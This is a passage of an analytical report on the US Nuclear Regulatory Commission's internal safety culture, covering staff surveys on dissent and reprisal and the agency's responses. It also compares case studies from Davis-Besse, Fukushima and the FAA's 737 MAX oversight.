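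Lochbaum obtained an uncensored copy of the page on DPO filers from a confidential source. The percentages for the first survey suggest nine respondents. In the second survey, every figure was 0 or 100 per cent, and 100 per cent of respondents reported a negative consequence. The Dissenter appears to be describing this result when it refers to "every single respondent", but Lochbaum concedes that there may have been only one. He adds that more than one filer has told him privately that they reported negative consequences in the survey.

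The NRC said it withheld these figures because there were few filers and some of their names were public. Lochbaum called this reason bogus because the responses were anonymous. But the agency had a point, because anonymity does not protect a small group whose members all answer alike. That may be why it withheld the response rates too. The agency's argument is weaker for figures the press had reported four years earlier.

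The OIG's October 2010 audit of the non-concurrence process is better evidence because it went beyond opinions. Some employees had claimed that their managers gave them lower ratings for filing non-concurrences. The OIG confirmed that in several instances the filer's score dropped in the rating period right after the filing, but it could not establish that the filing was the cause. To do that, it would have needed to know how often ratings fell in the same period among similar employees who had not filed. The NRC has the records for this comparison, which would be quick because few employees have filed.

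Official complaints also do not show how common reprisal was. The Office of Enforcement asked several other offices and the union for their records and found possibly five reports of reprisal in three years. By comparison, the agency received an average of 19 formal complaints of employment discrimination a year. The count of five could be too low, because nobody was responsible for collecting such reports and the agency's anti-harassment policy did not cover harassment over differing views. It could also be too high, because a complaint passed from one office to another may have been counted twice. The surveys of all staff had never asked employees whether they had suffered reprisal themselves.

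An engineer who answered "?" when asked about the consequences of dissent may have had good reason to be unsure, because even the legal position was unclear. In 2015 the NRC's training materials told employees that the Energy Reorganization Act protected them as whistleblowers. The agency removed this statement in 2017 because it was not settled whether the Act covers NRC staff, although other whistleblower laws do.

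Departing employees have less reason to be guarded than current staff. Between January 2014 and March 2017, 7 per cent of those who answered the agency's exit survey named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision to leave. That is lower than the share of current staff who feared consequences, but the questions differ, since someone can be afraid to speak up and still leave for a better salary.

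### The agency's response

Congress required the NRC to report on what it had done about the study. The agency's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, from early 2019, described the study as "not a consensus product" and not the agency's final analysis. The quoted description is accurate, because several members of the group had thought some of the ideas, including a new policy against reprisal, were unnecessary. The Executive Director for Operations acted on seven of the nine proposals.

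By then the agency had finished an assessment of its dissent procedures and planned a month of events to promote them. It had decided against writing the full anti-reprisal policy the study proposed and was instead considering a neutral fact-finding process for employees who alleged retaliation. It had also sent the OIG suggested questions for the next staff survey, as the study had recommended.

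A group of managers reviewed the 2015 OIG survey and the 2016 and 2017 FEVS results, and recommended no further action because they found "neutral to slightly positive trends" in willingness to use the procedures. This part of the response is hard to reconcile with the surveys. FEVS results had improved between 2016 and 2017, but the questions were about raising concerns in general. In the OIG survey, which covered the DPO program by name, willingness to use the program had fallen by seven points since 2012.

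### What single cases can show

In 2016 a group of NRC engineers petitioned their own agency over an electrical vulnerability at nuclear plants. Their petition shows that some employees will press a safety concern openly, and it suggests they thought the usual internal channels were not enough. But unraised objections leave no record, so the petition cannot show how many of their colleagues had similar worries and said nothing.

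Lochbaum's correspondence has the same limitation on a larger scale. He joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1996, and in every year but one he heard from more NRC employees than from workers at all the country's nuclear plants combined, even though the plants employ far more people. But a plant worker with a grievance can take it to the NRC, which was receiving about 150 allegations of discrimination a year, mostly from plant employees and contractors. An NRC employee has no outside nuclear regulator to go to, so a well-known critic of the agency is a more obvious person to contact. Utility Dive, a trade publication, also mentions a 2017 report by the Better Government Association, a watchdog group, which warned that the NRC downplayed safety concerns from its employees.

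Other cases suggest the opposite problem. Lutz and Cole describe a technical reviewer who misunderstood the wider safety design of a reactor system and raised an objection that went up to the branch chief and then the division director. The objection turned out to be unfounded, and the agency later held a training session on the design. Lutz and Cole see this as a breakdown in technical oversight, but the reviewer also spoke up when something looked wrong, as a safety agency asks its staff to do. An agency that encourages staff to raise concerns will get some false alarms along with the real ones, and one anecdote cannot show whether the NRC gets too many.

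### A new mission and new deadlines

The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear technology, required the NRC to change its mission statement. The new statement had to provide for efficient regulation that does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commissioners approved the wording in January 2025. In May, Executive Order 14300 went further and directed that the mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety".

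The order also changed the conditions in which staff work. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), the NRC must reorganise and reduce its staff, although teams that license new reactors may grow. It must set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and enforce them by capping its hourly fees. It must also cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the minimum the law allows. The final rules are due by late November 2026, 18 months after the order.

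The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mission Alignment* (2025), a November report to Congress, described all this as "strategic culture reform". The agency planned new performance measures and revised performance plans for individual employees, and it was working on "streamlining the processes for managing differing views". The guidance for staff still calls safety and security the starting point for every decision, and it also asks employees to consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong.

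The commissioners stressed different things when they addressed the workforce that September. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript, *All Employees Meeting* (2025), Chairman David Wright rejected the complaint that the agency is too big, too slow and too costly. "We've made that change, and the culture here has changed," he told staff, and pointed to a reactor design review they had finished early and under budget. Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned against letting "artificial timelines" shorten safety decisions and urged anyone who saw it happening to speak up. Commissioner Matthew Marzano acknowledged that many employees felt strained by uncertainty and outside pressure.

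The first question, one of the two with the most staff votes, was about working from home. The meeting was open to the public and the press, and few people would accuse a manager of cutting corners there, so the choice of question is weak evidence that staff had no safety concerns.

Crowell also called the workforce his greatest concern. The 40 per cent attrition he mentioned was at the Commission itself, which was down to three members, and not among the staff. There is no reliable total for staff departures since the order. Lutz and Cole report that many senior leaders had recently left and that nearly a third of employees were eligible to retire. One participant in their workshop said that "the exodus of quality talent scares the hell out of me". If experienced reviewers leave, fewer people may be able to recognise a subtle problem, even if those who remain feel free to report one.

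The OIG's five management challenges for fiscal year 2026 are regulatory reform, the restart of closed plants, information security and artificial intelligence, new reactor designs, and finances. Staff culture and dissent are not listed separately. The first challenge includes "ensuring regulatory integrity", but the OIG's discussion of it is about rules, deadlines and staffing levels. The omission doesn't mean that all is well with dissent, because the OIG chose only five subjects and had not surveyed the staff for more than five years.

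### Too slow, or too hard on dissent?

Critics of the NRC complain that it is so cautious that it delays useful technology for little gain in safety. Critics also complain that it discourages its own experts from raising safety problems. These complaints seem to contradict each other, but there is evidence for both.

The best recent account of the first complaint comes from the workshop and interviews that Lutz and Cole held in 2025 with former NRC commissioners, managers and staff. Participants thought employees relied too much on written guidance and too little on engineering judgement. One said the agency "went too far and now there is rigidity". The Commission itself almost never met its own voting timelines, which run from 10 to 60 business days. DPOs could take years, and the agency had historically given them equal weight, however small the risk.

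Most of these people had held senior posts, and the list of their former positions includes five commissioners and four Executive Directors for Operations but only one engineer. The OIG's surveys have consistently found that senior managers think far better of the dissent procedures than their staff do, so it means little that the account of these discussions is about delay and cost rather than reprisal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also wants new reactors licensed faster. Even so, participants defended the DPO program, and one said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO."

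Lutz and Cole propose matching the response to a dispute's safety significance. Their model is an existing NRC process that lets inspectors drop a question about a plant's licence once they have judged it to be of very low safety significance. The inspectors record why, and the question stays open to new information. Treating DPOs the same way would save time on trivial disputes, but people who file DPOs often disagree with management about how significant a problem is. Suppose the inspector with the failing backup pump challenges a report that calls the weakness minor. If the managers who approved the report also decide how much attention her challenge deserves, they may give it little because they already think the weakness is minor. Someone outside her chain of command would have to make that judgement. A less risky proposal from Lutz and Cole is to have the filer confirm that managers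 have summarized her concern correctly, as already happens in non-concurrence.

Both complaints can be true, because an agency can take three years over a dispute and also give a poor performance rating to the employee who started it. The delay may turn colleagues against her if it holds up their project. Faster decisions would help her if they were still fair, but would harm her if nobody had time to read her argument. Evidence that the NRC is slow therefore does not show that it listens to dissent, and staff may be afraid even if its reviews are not too quick.

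The staff surveys cannot show whether the NRC is too cautious. Employees can report that they feel pressed for time or constrained by guidance, but their answers cannot establish whether an extra six months of review prevented an accident or only cost the applicant money. Judging that would require examining what the NRC found in its long reviews and whether shorter ones would have missed it. The surveys are more useful on dissent, because asking employees is a reasonable way to measure whether they fear speaking up. They still cannot show whether managers punish those who do, which would require a comparison of ratings and promotions that the 2010 audit lacked.

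The surveys also can't show what the new deadlines have done, because they ended in 2020. Past questionnaires included questions about whether people sacrifice quality to meet deadlines and whether they would be willing to file a DPO. If the OIG asked staff both questions again, it could at least find out whether employees think the faster pace has made it harder to object.

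## What has the NRC done with the results?

After each survey the NRC has briefed its managers, and since at least 2013 the contractor has helped them draft action plans for their own offices. The agency has also created a safety culture post, new training and a programme to change its culture. There is much less evidence that any of this made staff more confident about raising differing views. In 2015 only 37 per cent of respondents agreed that significant action had followed the previous survey.

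### From results to action plans

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General sends the results to the people who run the agency. It addressed its memorandum on the 2005 survey to the Executive Director for Operations and the Chief Financial Officer, and in 2009 it also addressed office directors and regional administrators by name.

Managers start working on the results before the report comes out. The 2012 questionnaire closed on September 28, and Towers Watson briefed staff on November 8. That month the agency wrote on its blog, in a post reproduced by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2012), that the results were generally positive but that the ability to challenge the prevailing view needed special attention. In the week of January 8, 2013, managers attended "Results-to-Action" workshops, where they analysed their own offices' results and worked on plans. The NRC Office of the Inspector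 General published the report in March. The contractor held a two-day workshop after the 2015 survey and a three-part workshop after the 2020 survey, and at both it also taught managers to use its action-planning software.

The contractor's written advice is general. In the 2015 report, it suggested asking staff how to make the DPO program and non-concurrence more effective, and told senior leaders to tell the truth, share the facts and avoid favouritism. The NRC Office of the Inspector General published the same advice to leaders almost word for word in the 2020 report, although opinions of management had fallen sharply in the meantime. The advice is sensible, but it would be hard to check whether a manager had followed it.

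The OIG also uses the results to help choose its audits. Its October 2010 audit of the non-concurrence process may be an example, since the 2009 survey had found that some staff doubted the dissent procedures. There is no known statement that the survey prompted the audit.

### No formal recommendations

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (OIG) lists the 2015 survey report under the type "Other", with no recommendations. The report does contain advice, including that senior management should continue the planning it began at the workshops. But none of this advice is a formal recommendation, the kind that the OIG tracks until the agency has dealt with it.

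The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of NRC's Implementation of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* shows how the OIG tracks recommendations. One recommendation from the evaluation for fiscal year 2020 concerned how much security risk the agency was prepared to accept. The NRC was slow to complete the work, and asked in its written reply to move the completion date to the first quarter of fiscal year 2024. The OIG accepted the proposed action and specified what the NRC had to update before the OIG would close the recommendation. It kept the recommendation on the list as "Open: Resolved", so anyone could see that the work was unfinished.

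A survey action plan has no such record. If a regional administrator drops her plan after a year, she misses no OIG deadline, and the OIG might not learn of it until the next survey.

There is a reasonable case for leaving recommendations out, because the OIG could hardly judge when a recommendation that staff trust their leaders had been met. But it could recommend something specific, such as a yearly public account of what each office had done, and any refusal by the NRC would be on record.

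### The task force of 2008 and 2009

The agency's response to the 2009 survey is the best documented, although much of it began before the survey. In April 2008 the commissioners told staff to look for ways to improve the NRC's internal safety culture, and the Internal Safety Culture Task Force began work in October. The commissioners wanted the task force's report within three months of the next OIG survey. When the survey was delayed to May 2009, they agreed that the task force should finish first and that staff should later compare its findings with the survey's.

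The task force, whose members included NRC staff union representatives, interviewed managers, held a public meeting and collected anonymous comments online. An outside firm ran 20 focus groups for it. R. W. Borchardt, then Executive Director for Operations, sent the task force's report to the commissioners in April 2009 with staff paper SECY-09-0068. In *Report of the Task Force on Internal Safety Culture*, Borchardt (2009) told them that staff agreed with the task force's recommendations. The table shows progress on the recommendations by January 2010.

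| Recommendation | Progress by January 2010 |
|---|---|
| Include safety culture in the strategic plan and in performance management | Specialists were helping to write the new plan, and supervisors had new guidance |
| Train staff in safety principles and interpersonal skills | Senior leaders had attended seminars, and a course for supervisors had run once |
| Evaluate how the agency identifies and resolves problems | A contractor had begun the evaluation |
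| Make offices accountable for keeping procedures current | Staff were considering options |
| Appoint a safety culture adviser or group | The Office of Enforcement had filled a permanent post in October 2009 |

The effort had one full-time post and $500,000 for fiscal year 2010. The Office of Enforcement had planned to request $1 million for 2011 but requested $500,000 again.

Martin Virgilio, who signed both of Borchardt's papers on his behalf, suggested there was little to fix. He told the commissioners in 2009 that the NRC had "very consistently demonstrated" the characteristics of a good internal safety culture.

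### Comparing the task force with the survey

In the second paper, SECY-10-0009, *Internal Safety Culture Update*, Borchardt (2010) compared the task force's findings with the survey results and concluded that they generally agreed. In the focus groups, some staff had worried that the agency cared more about targets than quality. In the survey, only 40 to 60 per cent gave favourable answers on whether people avoid sacrificing quality to meet targets or for personal or political reasons, though 91 per cent thought their own unit's work was excellent. Both sources also showed doubts about the dissent procedures.

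The survey and the task force produced different results on whether employees knew what safety culture meant. In the survey, 88 per cent said they clearly understood the NRC's safety culture. When the task force asked people to explain the idea, most non-technical staff were unsure what it meant or whether it applied to them. Borchardt treated the single survey question as inconclusive. The task force's evidence is probably better, because people often think they understand an idea until they have to explain it.

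Staff decided that the recommendations needed no changes. They promised to further analyze issues that had come up only in the survey, such as whether the agency held everyone to the same ethical standards. After a leadership meeting in November 2009, the Executive Director's office asked every office and region for an action plan.

The NRC also promised to review its whole "open, collaborative working environment" after each future survey. This replaced the annual review of the DPO program, which the Executive Director had dropped in April 2009. The new review would cover more, including non-concurrence and interviews with people who had filed dissents, but it would happen only every three or four years. Staff had to begin the first one within a year of the next survey's final results. Those came out in March 2013, so the deadline was March 2014.

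### What the 2012 scores showed

A focus group in Region IV discussed the 2009 survey and the dissent procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists later obtained the group's report under the Freedom of Information Act. Some participants had used the open door policy to tell a manager about problems with their immediate supervisor. In every case they described, the supervisor found out and promptly confronted them. One participant described the unwritten rule on non-concurrence as "you will not — not concur." Participants expected the survey to have little or no effect on the culture.

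The group seems to have been right about its own region, where opinions of management and of the dissent procedures had fallen sharply by 2012. The group probably met before the 2012 survey. If so, the region had been warned that managers were passing on the names of people who complained, a specific problem it could have tackled. There is no known record of what the region did about this.

Results across the whole agency were more mixed. The table uses Towers Watson's figures for 2012 to track some of the weak points that Borchardt identified in the 2010 paper.

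| Item | Favourable in 2009 | Favourable in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The Executive Director's updates improve internal communication | 66% | 79% |
| My supervisor adequately explains how differing views were resolved | 50% | 57% |
| The DPO program has no negative effect on careers | 37% | 36% |
| All employees are held to the same ethical standards | 73% | 64% |
| I have heard of a supervisor reacting negatively to a differing view (reversed) | 64% | 51% |

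The first two items rose while most of the survey's categories were level or falling, so a general rise in morale probably doesn't explain the improvement. The new training may have helped supervisors explain their decisions better. But staff became no more confident that dissent was safe, and more of them had heard of someone getting into trouble for dissenting.

### From the 2013 workshops to the 2015 survey

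The OIG's March 2013 memorandum named seven areas for senior management to improve. Six can be tracked to 2015 through individual survey items. Some of the figures come from adding or subtracting published differences, so they may be off by a point.

| Area named in 2013 | Item | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and non-concurrence | The DPO program has no negative effect on careers | 36% | 31% |
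| Management | Management respects human differences | 74% | 73% |
| Development | The NRC retains its most talented people | 58% | 54% |
| Image | All employees are held to the same ethical standards | 64% | 62% |
| Senior management | Significant action followed the previous survey | 41% | 37% |
| Quality focus | We too often sacrifice quality to meet targets (reversed) | 47% | 43% |

None of the six scores rose, which is a poor result for three years of action planning. The result may look slightly worse than it was, because the 2015 figures come from the contractor's list of items that scored below a benchmark, which would omit any item that had recovered. The seventh area, performance reviews, has no item on the list and may have improved. Scores might also have fallen further without the plans.

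### What staff thought of the response

The item on significant action comes closest to measuring what staff think of how the agency used the survey. The published score fell from 41 per cent in 2012 to 37 per cent in 2015. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported a drop of five points rather than four, probably because of rounding. The 2015 score was also ten points below the US national norm, which must therefore be about 47 per cent, so employees elsewhere don't rate the response to their surveys very highly either.

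In 2012, 41 per cent of respondents agreed that significant action had followed the previous survey, 17 per cent disagreed and 41 per cent answered "?". So about seven in ten of those with an opinion thought the agency had acted. In 2015, 63 per cent did not agree, and the contractor concluded that participants felt the agency had not taken significant action. That was too harsh, because the 63 per cent includes everyone who answered "?". Some of them had probably joined since the previous survey, and others may not have known that a new course or procedure was a response to it. The OIG saw the many neutral answers in 2012 as an opportunity, but fewer people agreed in 2015.

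The survey response rate is a poor guide to what staff thought of what the NRC did with the results. In 2009 the contractor thought the very high rate came partly from staff's belief that the agency would act on their answers. The rate fell in 2012 and 2015, which would fit a loss of that belief, but it rose again in 2020, when opinions of management were much worse.

### Later reforms and the response to the 2020 survey

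The NRC has kept adjusting how it handles dissent since the DPO program began in the late 1970s. Staff confidence in the procedures had not recovered by the 2020 survey, a year after the agency told Congress about its response to the reprisal study. No survey is known to have followed the streamlining the agency reported in November 2025, so there are no staff scores to measure its effect with.

After the 2020 survey, the agency prepared a "culture improvement strategy". NRC slides list three "emerging risks" from the survey: attracting and keeping talented people, management's sense of direction, and staff's understanding of the agency's goals. These match the contractor's list of the main areas for improvement. Neither list includes the dissent procedures or the fall in the safety index.

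The Executive Director also set up a Culture Improvement Team, and the NRC launched an Agency Desired Culture Initiative to align its culture with its vision of "being a modern, risk-informed regulator". According to the NRC, each of the Executive Director's staff offices had a plan in 2020 that included building a culture to "embrace change", although the agency did not present these plans as a response to the survey. A programme to make staff more comfortable with change might raise survey scores without addressing whether their fears about the risk-informed approach were justified.

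There is little evidence of any effect. In the government-wide survey for fiscal year 2021, the NRC scored 76 per cent on engagement, compared with 77 per cent for medium-sized agencies. One year's score cannot show an improvement, and by 2023 the NRC ranked near the bottom of that group.

### The charge of a double standard

The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the NRC makes plant owners fix problems that it tolerates in its own offices, and wants Congress to require the agency to restore trust between staff and managers. In a post following its February 2017 report, the group suggests that senior managers fail to act because they do not see the problem. According to the post, the contractor said at a briefing that the gap between senior managers and the rest of the staff was wider than at any other organisation it had surveyed.

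The same post is wrong to claim that the NRC had "taken no steps" to remedy its own safety culture problems. By January 2010 the agency had created a permanent position, started training and asked every office for an action plan. The post itself mentions records of "very few actions" after the 2009 survey. A fairer criticism is that the NRC took many steps but cannot show that they worked.

The NRC also formally demands less of plants than the charge suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in 2014 that the agency's 2011 policy statement encourages plant owners to maintain a good safety culture but does not require it. But in serious cases the NRC has put strong pressure on companies, most clearly when it kept Davis-Besse shut.

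The NRC asked its offices for plans about two months after the OIG published the 2009 results. That compares fairly well with the response of Shaw Modular Services, a supplier where an outside assessment found a chilled work environment in February 2012. In a presentation headed "Safety Culture Gone Wrong", the NRC noted that a year later the company still had no plan to deal with the problems.

The NRC is weaker on outside checks. A review of its oversight of plants recommended that it be able to conduct an independent safety culture evaluation at some plants with less serious performance problems, if circumstances warranted it. The OIG surveys the NRC's own staff independently, but no outside body routinely checks whether managers carry out the resulting plans. When Utility Dive asked about the reprisal study, a spokesman replied that the agency "strongly believes" in an open working environment.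 Borchardt's two papers are a better defence because they list actions and dates that others can check.

### How to tell whether the survey helped

To show that the survey caused an improvement, the NRC would need to trace a change in practice to a survey result, then compare the offices that made the change with those that did not. Suppose some offices had worked on retaliation after the 2012 survey, and by 2015 their scores on that item had risen by three points while scores elsewhere had fallen by seven. That would be good evidence, provided the two groups had started with similar scores. Offices with unusually low scores tend to improve somewhat anyway, so they should be compared with other low-scoring offices that worked on something else.

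No known study has compared what each office planned to do about its results with its scores. The OIG has the scores, and the contractor's software may hold a record of the plans, so the comparison might take little work. The best existing evidence in the survey's favour is the long rise in scores up to 2009, which the contractor credited partly to the agency's response. But the agency was also growing for much of that time.

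Even a good comparison of survey scores would show only whether staff felt better. To find out whether they were treated better, the NRC could also check, for example, whether supervisors in Region IV still learned the names of people who had used the open door policy.

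## Is there evidence that a regulator's own culture affects safety?

There is some evidence that a regulator's own culture affects safety, mostly from official inquiries into accidents and near misses. Investigators found regulators that put off decisions, overruled their own experts or failed to pass on warnings. But law, money or industry influence also played a part each time, and the inquiries do not show how much of the harm came from staff culture. Researchers have linked nuclear plant workers' opinions to plant performance, but no known study has tested that link at a regulator.

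### From a hazard to a decision

A regulator deals with a hazard in four steps: a staff member notices it, that person tells someone, people with authority give the concern a proper hearing, and the agency makes the company fix the problem. Culture affects safety if it makes any of these steps more or less likely.

One weak step can greatly reduce the share of hazards the agency deals with, even if the other steps work well. If each of the four steps works nine times in ten, the agency deals with about 66 per cent of hazards (0.9⁴). If only 62 per cent of the people who notice a hazard speak up, and the other steps work as before, the figure drops to about 45 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the 62 per cent is the share of NRC staff who said in 2015 that they would file a DPO, and the other numbers are invented.

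The NRC's staff survey mostly shows whether employees speak up and are heard. It can't show whether inspectors are inspecting the right things, or whether the agency has the legal power and the staff to act on what they find.

### Davis-Besse and the delayed inspection

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that Lochbaum compared with the NRC, is the best documented American case. After it shut down for refuelling on February 16, 2002, workers found a hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through all six inches of steel over an area about five inches long. Only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick held the coolant in. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the GAO, Congress's audit office, called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

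The NRC had been worried about a different defect. Other plants had found cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the nozzle could shoot out and the reactor could lose its coolant. In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect by December 31. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March. All six other plants of the same make had found cracking, so NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down.

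The agency never issued the shutdown order, and the OIG's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) describes how that happened. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16 and to take precautions until then, such as running the reactor slightly cooler. On November 28, a manager asked 12 to 16 staff to vote on the offer, and three voted for the shutdown order instead. He then called a second vote on the narrower question of whether a nozzle failure or another serious event was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed it was not. The director of the reactor office later asked the three dissenters whether they were comfortable with the outcome, and they said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent.

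Three people objected in front of their colleagues, and a senior manager sought them out, so staff do not seem to have been afraid to speak. Fear may still have kept the three from going further, since only about half of respondents to the OIG's survey the following year thought it safe to speak up, but the OIG reported no such fear.

The change of question is more troubling. The draft order rested on the owner's failure to show that the plant was safe to run. In the second vote, staff said whether they expected an accident, which is a much easier test for a plant to pass. The OIG concluded that the agency seemed to have informally begun requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. It also found that a desire to limit the owner's costs had largely driven the delay.

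In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC Chairman Richard Meserve (2003) rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners. He replied that staff had agreed there was no significant safety concern, that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted, and that nobody making the decision knew about the corrosion. He is right that the hole in the lid does not prove the judgement about the cracks was wrong, but the accurate prediction does not show that the decision was made well. The NRC did not write down its safety rationale until a year later, a lapse that Meserve conceded, and its own staff had noted that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles for such decisions.

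Much of the pressure also came from outside the staff's culture. Reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was an official goal of the agency. Deregulation of electricity markets had shifted more of the cost of a shutdown from customers to shareholders. Inspection equipment was scarce, and one engineer thought the country had only two suitable sets. The staff had chosen December 31 for practical reasons, so they struggled to explain why the plant would be less safe on January 1.

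### The warning from April 2000

The OIG's second inquiry found that the NRC had missed signs of the corrosion during the plant's previous refuelling shutdown, in April 2000, nearly two years before workers discovered the hole. This failure mattered more than the delay over the nozzles, which lasted less than seven weeks.

The inspector general, Bell (2004), wrote in the memorandum *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the NRC inspector based at the plant told his regional manager about adverse conditions, but the manager did not pass this on to other regional managers for evaluation. Earlier inspection reports had recorded longstanding leaks and corrosion, but managers did not discuss them at performance reviews or alert the inspectors working on the shutdown. Headquarters had not told the regions what it required of plants on this subject. NRC managers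 accepted that this was an "institutional failure".

The inspector raised his concern, but his superiors did not pass it on. He and his colleagues also did not understand how serious the issue was, which Bell blamed on the agency's failure to tell them about its wider work on leaks. Asking staff whether they feel free to raise concerns would not have revealed this, because an inspector could truthfully answer yes even if raising them had no effect.

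It is reasonable to call a habit of not sharing information part of an agency's culture, though poor procedures or overwork can produce the same result. The NRC thought attitudes were part of the problem, and its own review's recommendations included training managers and staff to keep a questioning attitude during inspections. Bell complained that the agency's fixes dealt with boric acid and corrosion but did not address the general communication failures.

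The OIG surveyed staff in 2002 after the hole in the reactor was discovered. The discovery may have contributed to that year's fall on the item about commitment to public safety. But the overall trend suggested that the agency was recovering, and no one could have told from it that the NRC had just failed to detect the hole.

### Fukushima and the regulator that waited

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. The commission called the accident "manmade", blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. It found that regulators and the company had several chances to act but "deliberately postponed decisions", according to Common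 Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

If that is right, Japan's regulators did not act on a risk they could have reduced. The commission described the relationship between TEPCO and the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. That finding concerns industry influence, and we learn little from it about whether junior officials were afraid to object. Even frank objections might have achieved nothing if their superiors had already decided to wait.

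Other findings are closer to culture. A presentation by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists a rigid inspection programme and a widespread assumption that plants were safe, which regulators did not challenge. It also lists a fragmented regulatory structure, which is a matter of law and organisation. The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant that completes them as safe. Officials who work this way are less likely to notice a danger that the tasks don't cover.

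The review contrasts this with the NRC's rules, which set an objective and leave the method to the company. However, the NRC similarly overlooked a hazard at Davis-Besse. It had asked plants to look for cracks, but an NRC engineer told the OIG that corrosion of the lid "was not on the radar screen".

Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the Japanese commission surveyed displaced residents and people who worked at the plant during the accident, but its account of the commission's methods mentions no survey of the regulator's staff. The commission traced the root causes to organisational and regulatory systems rather than the competence of individuals, according to its summary in beSpacific's *Report*. Fukushima is therefore strong evidence that a weak regulator can leave a known danger in place, but it offers little evidence that the regulator's internal working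 climate was the reason.

### The Federal Aviation Administration after the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, surveyed its staff only after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. It hired the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to question its aviation safety employees in late 2019 and hold focus groups in early 2020. MITRE sent the survey to about 7,000 people, and 25 per cent replied, according to AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business*. MITRE's draft report is dated February 28, 2020, according to a list of documents held by the House Transportation Committee. Congress received a summary on August 7.

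Bloomberg News reported in *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020) that only 39 per cent of survey respondents thought industry had an appropriate level of influence on the FAA's safety decisions. Employees also said that when companies complained to senior officials, staff were often told to find a "win-win" solution at the expense of safety. Many thought nobody held senior managers to account for decisions that favoured business, but they saw the new administrator, Steve Dickson, as committed to safety.

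The 39 per cent is hard to generalise because only about a quarter of those surveyed responded. Depending on what the rest thought, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 85 per cent, a much wider range than for the NRC's 2015 question about willingness to file a DPO. The crashes had also been in the news for months, so employees may have judged their managers more harshly than they would have while the FAA was certifying the aircraft.

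Inquiries give more direct evidence of what went wrong. The Nuclear Energy Agency's presentation cites a failure to listen, in which senior FAA managers acted against the safety recommendations of their own technical experts. It also cites excessive delegation of certification work to Boeing. Delegation depends on law and staffing, and can keep a hazard from reaching the regulator's engineers. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* quotes an FAA safety engineer who was excluded from the MAX certification. He said junior employees could give opinions when asked but otherwise had to "sit down and shut up". His exclusion may have done more damage than any reluctance to speak, because he could not comment on work he did not see.

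A separate inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee found that people who reported safety violations faced retaliation and that managers undermined front-line inspectors. Its staff reviewed about 13,000 pages of documents, but more than half of the information the chairman had requested was still missing or incomplete. The findings concern FAA oversight more broadly, so they do not establish that retaliation caused the flaws in the MAX.

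Dickson told Congress it was "completely unacceptable" that some FAA employees doubted their safety concerns were taken seriously. The FAA promised a programme that would let employees report concerns confidentially and without punishment, according to *FAA employees survey*, a Reuters story published in Focus Malaysia. Congress also required an annual safety culture survey of the FAA's aviation safety organisation, but no known law requires one at the NRC.

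### Survey scores and safety at nuclear plants

The best test of whether staff opinions are related to safety comes from the plants the NRC regulates. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a 2010 survey that covered 63 sites, 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. The survey's organisers invited about 100 randomly chosen people from each site, 6,333 in all. Of these, 48 per cent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The researchers averaged each site's answers and compared them with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

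The table gives the correlations for the overall survey score. A negative number means sites with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure of plant performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −.37* | −.27* |
| Allegations made to the NRC by people at the site | −.21 | −.36* |
| Inspection findings tied to culture-related causes | −.39* | −.20 |
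| Level of extra NRC oversight | −.23 | −.30* |
| Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | −.27* | −.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −.36* | −.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −.11 | −.31* |
| Industrial accidents to workers | .01 | −.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The significant correlations range from about −.26 to −.45, so survey scores shared 7 to 21 per cent of their variation with the performance measures. This is useful but leaves most of the differences between plants unexplained.

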